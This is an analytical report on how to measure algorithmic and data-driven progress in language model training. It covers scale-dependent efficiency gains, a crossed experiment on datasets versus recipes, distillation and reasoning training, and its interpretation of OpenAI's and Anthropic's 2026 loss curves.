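|---|---|---|---|
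| Transformer | LSTM: 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.76 | About 3,600 |
| LSTM | Transformer: 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.31 | About 365 |

The gain is ten times larger when the transformer, rather than the LSTM, has the 2023 budget. Both rows use the same curves, but giving the transformer that budget means comparing the models at a lower loss, where the curves are further apart. A developer using an LSTM would need 3,600 times as much compute to match a transformer trained on the 2023 budget. A developer who spent that budget on an LSTM could have matched the result with a transformer using 1/365 of the compute.

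These gains are calculated from rounded coefficients. Rounding in the two exponents alone could put the larger gain between about 1,600 and 8,200 and the smaller one between about 220 and 610. The ratio between them varies less, from roughly 7 to 14.

The yearly rate also depends on which model's compute follows the budget trend of 4.1-fold growth a year. According to the fits, the gain over the LSTM grows by 73 per cent a year if that model is the transformer and by 48 per cent if it is the LSTM. The published rate of 63 per cent lies between the two.

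A more recent reference model doesn't always give a slower rate, although Gundlach and colleagues warn that comparing with old models may overstate progress relative to current ones. Their formula for Chinchilla scaling allows a similar calculation for a transformer that follows the Kaplan rule, the 2020 advice to use most extra compute for a larger model. The table shows how much the gain grows in a year when the older method's compute rises 4.1-fold.

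| Reference model | Starting from 10²⁰ FLOP | Starting from 10²² FLOP | Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Transformer, Kaplan rule | 26% | 57% | 79% |
| Dense transformer, Chinchilla scaling | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At large budgets, progress looks faster against the Kaplan-rule transformer than against the much older LSTM, because the mistaken rule wastes much more compute as scale increases. The rate measured against the Kaplan-rule transformer also varies with the budget, so a halving time estimated at one budget would be wrong at another.

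The measured gain can still depend on which models are compared, even if we measure how much better the new model is instead of how much compute it saves. Ho, Denain and colleagues discuss this in an appendix to their work on combined benchmark scores. Their estimate of a sixfold gain a year assumes that better methods raise capability by the same amount at every compute budget. If they instead make capability rise faster with compute, the improvement is larger at larger budgets.

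### Small and large developers

How much a developer has gained from the past decade of research also depends on its budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 20-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 31 per cent a year. The 20-fold gain is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years. For a developer whose budget followed the trend, they calculate a gain of 2.1-fold a year.

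Below some compute budget, the transformer is no more efficient than the LSTM. Ho and colleagues noted that LSTMs can be more efficient at small scales, and the published fits for the two architectures cross at about 10¹³ FLOP.

The contrast is real, but 10¹⁶ FLOP is too little compute to represent a small company. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 12,000 times as much. At that scale, the fits give the transformer a gain of about 100 times or more over the LSTM. The 20-fold figure applies to small experiments and perhaps to hobbyists.

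Small developers can also benefit from distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from while using 3 per cent of the training compute. Such savings don't appear in a comparison of designs trained from scratch.

We can measure the advantage of large developers without choosing a reference model. Suppose one developer has 100 times the compute of another. If both train LSTMs, the fits imply that the larger developer's reducible loss is 27 per cent lower than the smaller one's. If both switch to transformers, both predict text better, but the gap widens to 35 per cent.

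*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models shared progress among developers with different budgets, treats a steeper scaling curve as a multiplier that grows with a language model's total compute. Including this multiplier would amount to multiplying one of the growth rates in the paper's model by a constant, so the paper's conclusions would not change. Scale dependence makes a large difference to an estimate of how much a particular developer gained, but much less to a model that already assumes unequal growth in compute.

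Small budgets also make good methods harder to recognise. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale, but reports that similar innovations helped little or even worsened performance in small tests. A developer limited to small tests could reasonably reject a method that would greatly help a larger rival.

### Comparing with last year's model

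One reply is that researchers can avoid most of this trouble by comparing new methods with recent ones and updating the reference often. Few people still care how a new model compares with an LSTM. A developer who tests this year's methods against last year's at the same budget learns whether research is still producing gains. In the example of the unchanging transformers, this test would correctly show none.

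Yearly gains measured this way can be multiplied into a longer record, but the result is a different quantity from the totals above. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer improved efficiency about 77 times at the budgets of 2017, the year it appeared. Their formula gives a gain of about 2.5 times for Chinchilla scaling at the budget of 2022. Multiplying these by 2.6 for the scale-invariant innovations gives roughly 500 times, or 1.8 times a year since 2012. Their own total is 3,360 times because they calculate every gain at the larger budget of 2023. The remaining factor of almost seven comes from using existing methods in bigger runs.

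Even the total of 500 depends on when researchers made their discoveries. The gain from the original kind of transformer grows with budgets. If researchers had found it in 2020 instead of 2017, the recorded gain would have been about four times as large, given the historical growth in budgets. Forethought makes the same point about future discoveries, which may be worth more if they come later.

Frequently updating the comparison model also makes gains harder to measure. A year's gain may be less than a factor of two, and a small error in the measured loss could hide it. Multiplying the gains from many such comparisons would also compound any consistent error, such as tuning the new method more carefully than the old one.

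Another option is to measure progress toward a fixed target, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does with GPT-2's loss. The training time needed to reach that loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Larger budgets can't inflate this figure, because there is only one gain between any two methods at a given loss. The paper attributes the fall to algorithmic progress, but faster chips also reduce training time unless the comparison uses the same hardware throughout. A target as old as GPT-2 also misses most of the benefit of methods that help mainly in much larger runs.

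### What an estimate has to specify

A rate of progress is meaningful only if it is reported with the older method used for comparison, the measure of performance, the amount of compute, and whether the older or newer method uses that compute. The rate also depends on whether that amount stays fixed over the period or grows with the industry's budgets. An estimate that leaves out these details may be accurate for one purpose and badly wrong for another.

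Forethought gives the example of a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. According to its text, the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year. At that rate the limit would soon do little to constrain capabilities, which is a reason to restrict research as well. But developers under a limit can't keep making their training runs larger, so the relevant rate is the one at a fixed compute budget. Forethought expects that rate to be lower, which would make the limit more effective and weaken the case for restricting research.

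The difference can be very large. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI research could keep speeding itself up with no growth in compute or human staff. The standard estimate of efficiency progress is 0.99 a year in natural logarithms (2.7-fold), while the scale-independent part is 0.09 (9 per cent). One condition in his model is that efficiency grows faster than research input, which he puts at 0.86 a year. The standard estimate meets this condition, but the scale-independent part falls far short.

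Neither number is quite right for a world with fixed compute, because the standard estimate includes gains that came from larger compute budgets and the lower one leaves out scale-dependent innovations. A developer with a fixed budget still benefits when somebody discovers such an innovation. According to the fits, switching from an LSTM to a modern transformer improves compute efficiency by a factor of at least 26 even at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP.

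## How much of the gain comes from better data

Developers who train a new model usually change the training text as well as the methods, so estimates based on published models count gains from better text and better algorithms together. Some researchers think better text accounts for most of the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues excluded the effect of better text by training every model on the same web text.

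### What loss can and can't separate

In the regression by Ho and colleagues, a lower loss counts as growth in effective data whether it came from a better optimizer or more useful text. Better text alone can have a large effect. Adding Wikipedia and similar writing to one model's training data improved its WikiText score by as much as nearly four years of progress at the regression's average rate.

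A fixed test text can also hide improvements. A developer who replaces some web pages with worked solutions to maths problems may get a model that is much better at maths and slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia. Measuring each model's loss on its own training text doesn't help because, as Apple's *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out, easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality. Studies of training data therefore tend to compare benchmark scores, which are noisier and depend on the choice of benchmarks.

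The distinction matters partly because the two kinds of progress spread differently. Rivals can copy an algorithm from a paper, but text that a company pays experts to write stays with that company, unless others can train on its model's answers. Differences in data could partly explain the efficiency differences that Mertens and colleagues found between companies, since their regression doesn't separate data from methods. The two kinds of progress may also have different limits, since filtering can only select from text that already exists.

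### An experiment that varies both

The direct way to separate gains from data and gains from model design is to train old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, proposed this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and bet that most of the gains would come from the datasets. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one openly published model recipe, meaning the network design, optimizer and other training settings.

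The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on much larger web scrapes and uses a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

The researchers trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the model's size to find the best division of compute between parameters and tokens. All models used the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice, and calculated how much less compute the newer recipes and datasets needed to reach a given score. The table shows the gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP, with ranges of one standard deviation.

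| What changes from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 20 months |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 39 months |
| Both | About 15 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 18 months |

The gain from data was more than three times the gain from recipes. The gain from recipes, 24 per cent a year, is close to the 30 per cent Byrnes guessed for learning algorithms some months earlier.

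To find out whether new recipes need new data to work, the researchers compared the scores of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They fitted a simple additive model:

$$S_{ij} = \mu + m_i + d_j$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the score of recipe i with dataset j, μ is the average score, and $m_i$ and $d_j$ are the points that the recipe and the dataset add or subtract. If the model were exactly right, a better dataset would add the same number of points whichever recipe used it. The model accounts for 88 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the other 12 per cent includes noise as well as interactions between recipes and datasets. The researchers conclude that improvements from recipes and from data are mostly independent.

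If the compute savings multiplied, 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from recipes would give about 44 times, but the joint rate of 1.57 times a year compounds to only 15. By that measure, a developer who already had the 2025 dataset would gain only another 1.25 times from the 2025 recipe. One possible reason is that newer recipes may help less in small runs, and the new dataset and recipe together need less than 10¹⁸ FLOP to match the old pair's score at 10¹⁹. The researchers also trained each of the 49 combinations only once, and they think their error bars for the recipes are too narrow because they tuned few settings besides the learning rate.

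How datasets rank depends on the tests used. The Pile, which mixes 22 sources including medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers think that knowledge from such sources helps little on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They also expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger training runs, because it contains far more text.

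### Why the measured rate is below three times a year

A gain of 1.57 times a year is much slower than the roughly threefold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. The researchers give several reasons:

- Some methods help mainly in larger runs or with longer texts.
- The experiment kept the tokenizer fixed, and it gave no credit for changes that make a finished model cheaper to run.
- A different choice of recipe or dataset for any year would have changed the result.
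- Ho and colleagues measured loss, and benchmarks reward different improvements.
- Most of the datasets are selections from the same web crawl, so the experiment leaves out new sources, expert-written text and text generated by models.

The design also excludes the two largest algorithmic gains in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. The 2019 recipe is already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs doesn't count. Every combination uses its best balance of parameters and data, which removes any gain from Chinchilla scaling. The 3.7-times figure therefore measures later refinements to the transformer, and it would be misleading to say that data contributed three times as much as algorithms over the past decade.

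The researchers warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They argue that its main contribution was making large amounts of compute usable. In bigger training runs, the adjustments to a model's parameters can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, and memory can run out. Better placement of normalization, better starting values and more efficient attention calculations address these problems. A technique that stops a run of 10²⁵ FLOP from failing may save no compute at 10¹⁸, where the run would have succeeded without it. This is plausible, and their version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on the Pile even at small scale. But the experiment can't measure how much such work contributed.

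### Whether small models exaggerate the value of filtering

The largest frontier training runs use roughly 50 million times more compute than the largest runs in this experiment. The researchers suspect that filtering matters less at that scale. Low-quality data takes up capacity that a small model needs for learning from the useful data, but a large model has enough capacity for both.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1 per cent of the text. Throughout training, a model with 15 million parameters did better on four of the five filtered versions than on the full sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the full sample than on any filtered version.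 Large models even benefited from extra web pages whose words the team had shuffled into random order.

However, Mohri and colleagues were looking for the dataset that gives the best result when compute is unlimited. The larger the sample, the more training it took for the unfiltered version to outperform the filtered one. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, they estimate that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest current runs. They expect filtering to stay important while compute is the bottleneck.

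The Apple researchers found that the best filter becomes looser well before that point. They trained more than 500 models, mostly with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, and selected web pages that resembled practice questions from benchmarks. On average, this selection saved 4.7 times the compute needed with unfiltered text. The best share of the text to keep rose from about 3 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30 per cent at 10²³, roughly following

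$$F = 4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}$$

where F is the percentage kept and C is the training compute. Taken literally, this formula reaches 100 per cent at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within current budgets. It doesn't contradict the much higher threshold from Mohri and colleagues, because the Apple team started with text that others had already cleaned. They also warn that the formula may fail as the share approaches 100 per cent.

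*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, since a small set of excellent documents lacks variety. This is a reason to filter less strictly.

Data still makes a clear difference in larger runs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, cites Nvidia's comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. Each run used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the largest budget in the crossed experiment. Models trained on Nvidia's dataset, which combines filtered web pages with passages rewritten by a language model, scored 3 and 7 points higher on average than models trained on two other filtered datasets. Allen-Zhu's own improvement to the transformer added 0.8 to 1.5 points on a similar set of tests. The gains from data and design are only roughly comparable because the tests differ and the design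 gain comes from a single change.

Small experiments can also hide the benefits of better architectures. Allen-Zhu found that most differences between carefully tuned architectures disappeared in runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and became measurable only with at least a trillion tokens. So the crossed experiment probably overstates the value of filtering relative to architecture. But it may understate the value of more text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a well-balanced run needs fewer than the 9 billion tokens in OpenWebText. At 10²⁰ FLOP, it would need roughly 18 to 26 billion, depending on the scaling rule used, and would have to go through the dataset two or three times.

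### The broader case for data

Millidge argues for the importance of data mainly from experience in the field. He sees few recent algorithmic changes with a large effect, apart from training models to reason and adding a stage between pre-training and post-training. Both depend heavily on the right data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but perform far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to training data that is more plentiful and much closer to the skills benchmarks measure.

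The example supports his view but doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3 was also trained on more text. Millidge also points to spending on data. He puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI developers. Byrnes adds that companies would hardly spend billions of dollars a year on expert data if it didn't improve their best models. This spending is good evidence that the data helps, but we can't infer from it how much compute the data saves.

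Millidge compares recent progress to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. He thinks developers have been preparing models for the tests, and that the models have become worse at things nobody measures. The Apple experiments showed a similar pattern. Choosing text to suit ten benchmarks gave the best scores on those ten, but only 44.2 on 39 other benchmarks, where two other selection methods scored 46.3 and 46.4. The savings also ranged from 10.4 times on a school science test to 1.8 times on a test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to. A gain from data is therefore harder to summarise in one number than a gain from a better optimizer.

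Millidge admits his evidence is weak, calling it "theoretically just vibes". He also thinks algorithms have contributed more since 2024, through reinforcement learning, new attention designs and a new optimizer called Muon. The crossed experiment supports his view of data's role for small models trained on public web text, but it doesn't test the expert-written and synthetic data he considers most important.

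### Learning from other models

Synthetic data is text that a model generates for training. Developers can have a model rewrite web pages, as Nvidia did, or write new problems and solutions. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. This cut DistilBERT's training compute more than 30-fold with little loss of capability.

That saving depends on whether we count the compute used to train the model that produced the data. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP and uses its answers to train a small one with 10²³. If reaching the small model's performance without those answers would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the usual method gives a 30-fold gain. But the two runs together used more than three times as much compute as training without the answers would have. The company saves compute only if it wanted the large model anyway or can use its answers to train many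 small ones.

For Scher, who studies how quickly others catch up with the leading models, the gain of 30 is the right figure. Later developers can use models that already exist, so he sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models. The same figure would badly mislead someone asking how fast the best models would improve with fixed compute.

### The million-fold test

Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he finds hard to believe because their designs are so similar. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he suggests that better data explains much of the gain, and he finds synthetic data and distillation the most convincing part of Millidge's case. Ho and his colleague Arden Berg note in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on the output of an early reasoning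 model.

Even so, the measured gains fall far short of a million. In the crossed experiment, recipes and public datasets together gave a gain of about 15 times. Multiplying that by a saving as large as DistilBERT's gives about 500 times, which leaves a factor of 2,000 unexplained. Mixture-of-experts and other gains that grow with scale could account for part of that, but savings measured on different tests rarely multiply in full. Progress of three times a year would amount to about 730 times over six years, which is much easier to account for.

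Ho also doubts that distillation is the main source of fast progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid gains. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a sixfold gain per year this way. Scher points out that their results were similar when they included distilled models. If distillation were the main source, including those models should have raised the estimate noticeably.

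This is weaker evidence against better data in general as an explanation for the gain. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in the sample. The estimate also counts filtered web pages and expert-written answers as part of the quality of a model's methods. Better data could therefore explain most of the sixfold rate even if distillation explains little of it.

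### What pre-training measures miss

Some of the missing gain may come from post-training, which Ho's tenfold guess includes but the crossed experiment leaves out. The largest recent change in post-training is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI introduced the first such model, o1, in September 2024.

In August 2025, Ho and Berg estimated how much pre-training compute reasoning training is equivalent to. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model without reasoning training would need to match o1's score, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, which o1 was probably built on. On GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, the ratio was about 9. Across three science and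 maths benchmarks and several pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

A tenfold gain spread over the six years of the crossed experiment would add a factor of about 1.5 a year. Ho and Berg think the reasoning training behind it probably added less than 20 per cent to the original models' training compute. But roughly half the gain, in logarithmic terms, came from letting the model think for longer when answering, so developers save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. With extended thinking switched on, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

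The estimate could also be too low. Newer GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, but all of their improvement is counted in the fitted curve as an effect of compute. This overstates the effect of extra compute, so the calculated amount of compute needed to match o1 is too small. The pairing of models is also partly guesswork, and the gain varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, including a test of guessing where a photograph was taken.

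Reasoning training is hard to classify as either data or algorithms, because the learning method is an algorithm but needs large collections of problems with answers that a computer can check. Companies now also pay for simulated websites and software in which models can practise tasks. Researchers also lack good figures for post-training as a whole. Anthropic has put the efficiency gains from post-training at three times a year, but Ho notes that the company calls this an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

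More recent work measures how fast capabilities are improving without converting it into compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its combined index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The length of task that models can complete, as measured by METR, also began to grow about 40 per cent faster in October 2024. Reasoning training is a likely cause, but it can't be the only one if the April date is right, because o1 came out five months later.

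Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures, all of which focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. The exception is a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, but the test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so any change of pace is hard to detect.

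## What published loss curves show when compute is undisclosed

Large developers rarely publish the pre-training loss of their best models, so most recent estimates of algorithmic progress use benchmark scores instead. OpenAI made an exception in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), gave the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Two days later METR reported that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

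Because OpenAI didn't say how much compute each model took to train, the loss curves don't show whether research on training methods had become seven times more productive. A company can also lower a model's loss by paying for larger training runs.

### What OpenAI measured

The figures are for base models, which have finished pre-training but not post-training. OpenAI tested each one on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of the training data. Private code is less likely to leak into training than a public test such as WikiText.

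GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37 per cent, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47 per cent.

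Pachocki argues that most techniques for building AI systems draw on intelligence that comes from pre-training. He wants developers to compare losses and use them in shared safety standards.

### The two-line fit

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, which is 7.1 times as steep. They left out an unreleased internal model, whose loss is even lower. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

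The fit estimates four parameters (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) from at most 13 models, some of which may not be separate training runs. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which suggests that they share a base model or have very similar ones.

A straight line also describes the early years poorly. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023), which is roughly as much as the first line falls over its entire length, and at least three times as fast. A long plateau followed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The sevenfold ratio therefore compares 2026 with an average that mostly reflects the plateau.

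Release dates add some error because developers hold finished models for different lengths of time before releasing them. The second line falls by roughly 0.12 over only about nine months. If its first model had been ready three months before release and its last had been released as soon as it was finished, the true rate would be about 0.12 a year instead of 0.156.

### Whether the measurements could mislead

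Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has a vocabulary about twice as large. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this difference.

A larger vocabulary tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as a whole exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.90 would then be an improvement of about 6 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent calculated from the published losses. An uncorrected switch would therefore make the plateau look flatter than it was, and the later fall larger by comparison. A tokenizer change could have caused the 2026 fall itself only if OpenAI had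 switched again.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. A small sample does limited harm to comparisons between models, because every model predicts the same code and an unusually easy file lowers all their losses together. The problem is more serious if the sample differs from the text that models usually process.

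Code may be a special case. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training text as something developers still have to work out. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its models would predict code better without necessarily predicting anything else better. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some indirect reassurance. It studies how capability relates to base-model loss in openly available models, and its results were about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other training data. But those models came from other developers, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on OpenAI's private code.

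### Why a loss curve is not an efficiency estimate

Suppose the measurements are sound. In the scaling law from earlier sections, loss depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain G:

$$L = E + k\,(GC)^{-a}$$

The speed at which loss falls is then

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = a\,(L-E)\,(g_C+g_G)$$

where $g_C$ is the growth rate of training compute and $g_G$ the growth rate of efficiency. Only their sum affects the curve, so any mixture of the two that adds up to the same total produces the same losses. The efficiency term also combines better methods with better data, and data supplied the larger share in the small-scale experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

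The table gives an invented example with three models released six months apart. The irreducible loss E is 0.5, and a tenfold increase in effective compute removes 20 per cent of the reducible loss, which is close to the figure Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers. The first model's compute and efficiency are both set to 1.

| Model | Loss | Compute, history A | Efficiency, history A | Compute, history B | Efficiency, history B |
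|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.900 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.820 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Third | 0.756 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 25 |

In history A, the company uses a hundred times more compute but doesn't improve its methods or data. In history B, its compute only quadruples, but better methods and data make training 25 times as efficient, so the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every two and a half months. The losses are identical in both histories, falling by 0.144 over the year, which is close to the rate METR found for 2026.

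Outsiders can't reliably calculate the increase in effective compute because they don't know E, the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code. With the same exponent, lowering the loss by 0.156, from 0.90 to 0.744, takes about 160 times as much effective compute if E is 0.5, 22 times as much if E is 0.3, and 7 times as much if E is zero.

### Faster research, resumed scaling or a backlog

One reading is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do part of it. Mowshowitz thinks the data should make us more confident that progress in capabilities is accelerating. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. His forecast supports this reading only indirectly, because the burst would come after the fall on the chart.

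In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers the main rival explanation and thinks public information already accounts for most of the jump. According to gw, it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. The break in METR's plot falls close to the arrival, around March 2026, of a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then trained several larger models with compute it already had.

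This combines two causes. Resumed scaling raises C in the formula and would lower the loss even if nobody had found a better method. The backlog raises G, but it accumulated from research at an ordinary pace. A company can test better methods in small experiments for years, but they affect its loss curve only when it trains a new base model.

Rough arithmetic suggests that these two causes would be enough. If the compute available for a run kept growing at its historical rate of 4.1-fold a year, it would grow 17-fold over the two missed years. Under the assumptions of the table, that alone would lower the loss from 0.90 by about 0.10. If the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months, training would become 8 times as efficient over the same two years, which alone would lower the loss by about 0.07. Together they would lower it by 0.15, more than the 0.12 fall in METR's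 second line. OpenAI's actual budgets and scaling exponent may be quite different, but a steep fall after a long pause doesn't require faster research.

The timing is also plausible. gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 and cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more run. Loss kept falling through GPT-6.2 and the internal model, so Spud alone can't explain the whole drop, and gw's explanation also depends on the later scale-ups.

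gw doesn't insist that this account is true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. That seems right as a matter of method. Accelerated research should have to explain something that a pause and a recovery can't, and the OpenAI curve alone contains nothing of that kind.

### Anthropic's curve

A second company's data can help, because a pause at OpenAI shouldn't affect anyone else's loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's loss curve from the first Claude model to its latest internal ones. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

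Techkoll reports that, in METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This is what we would expect if much of OpenAI's break in trend was a recovery from a plateau. But a pause at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss would also fall faster. Anthropic may have increased its own compute faster in 2026, or its research may have become more productive.

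Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. The estimate by Mohri and colleagues implies about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest current runs. The disclosure makes it more likely that better methods and data contributed a good deal to Anthropic's recent models.

Still, an upper limit on compute only weakly constrains estimates of its growth. A company could increase its compute 90-fold, from 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and stay below the limit. The limit also covers most released models but not internal ones, such as the system at the lowest point on Anthropic's curve.

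### Why capability indices show no matching break

If base models suddenly became much better, benchmark scores should have risen faster too. METR compared the OpenAI curve with two indices that combine many tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own index (MCI). Neither shows a break at the corresponding time.

A comparison of two older models, neither of which had reasoning training, suggests how large the break could have been. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, about 0.027 lower than GPT-4o's, and scored 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. If every 0.027 drop in loss added ten points, the fall of 0.12 in 2026 would have added more than 40 points in nine months. The best models had previously been gaining about 15 points a year. One pair of models can't establish a general rule, but a gain anywhere near 40 points would be hard to miss.

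Post-training is a complication because it can raise scores a lot without affecting the base model's loss. At almost the same loss as GPT-4o, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum. He therefore argues against Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits to loss, because such a limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

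On 5 December three METR researchers proposed a more specific explanation. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working towards an answer, so a model can score higher even if its base model has hardly improved. The researchers think OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their performance comes from the base model and how much from using output tokens well. Both kinds of improvement raise scores on the ECI and MCI, since these indices let models use output tokens flexibly. The indices could therefore have risen steadily while the main source of improvement changed from better use of tokens during the plateau to better base models in 2026.

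This is a hypothesis from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. Its weakness is that the indices would show no break only if one source of improvement slowed down by about as much as the other sped up. Researchers could test it by making every model answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, the break in loss should then reappear in the scores. It would be harder to show that the use of tokens was what improved during the plateau, because, as Epoch AI points out, longer computation at answer time, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

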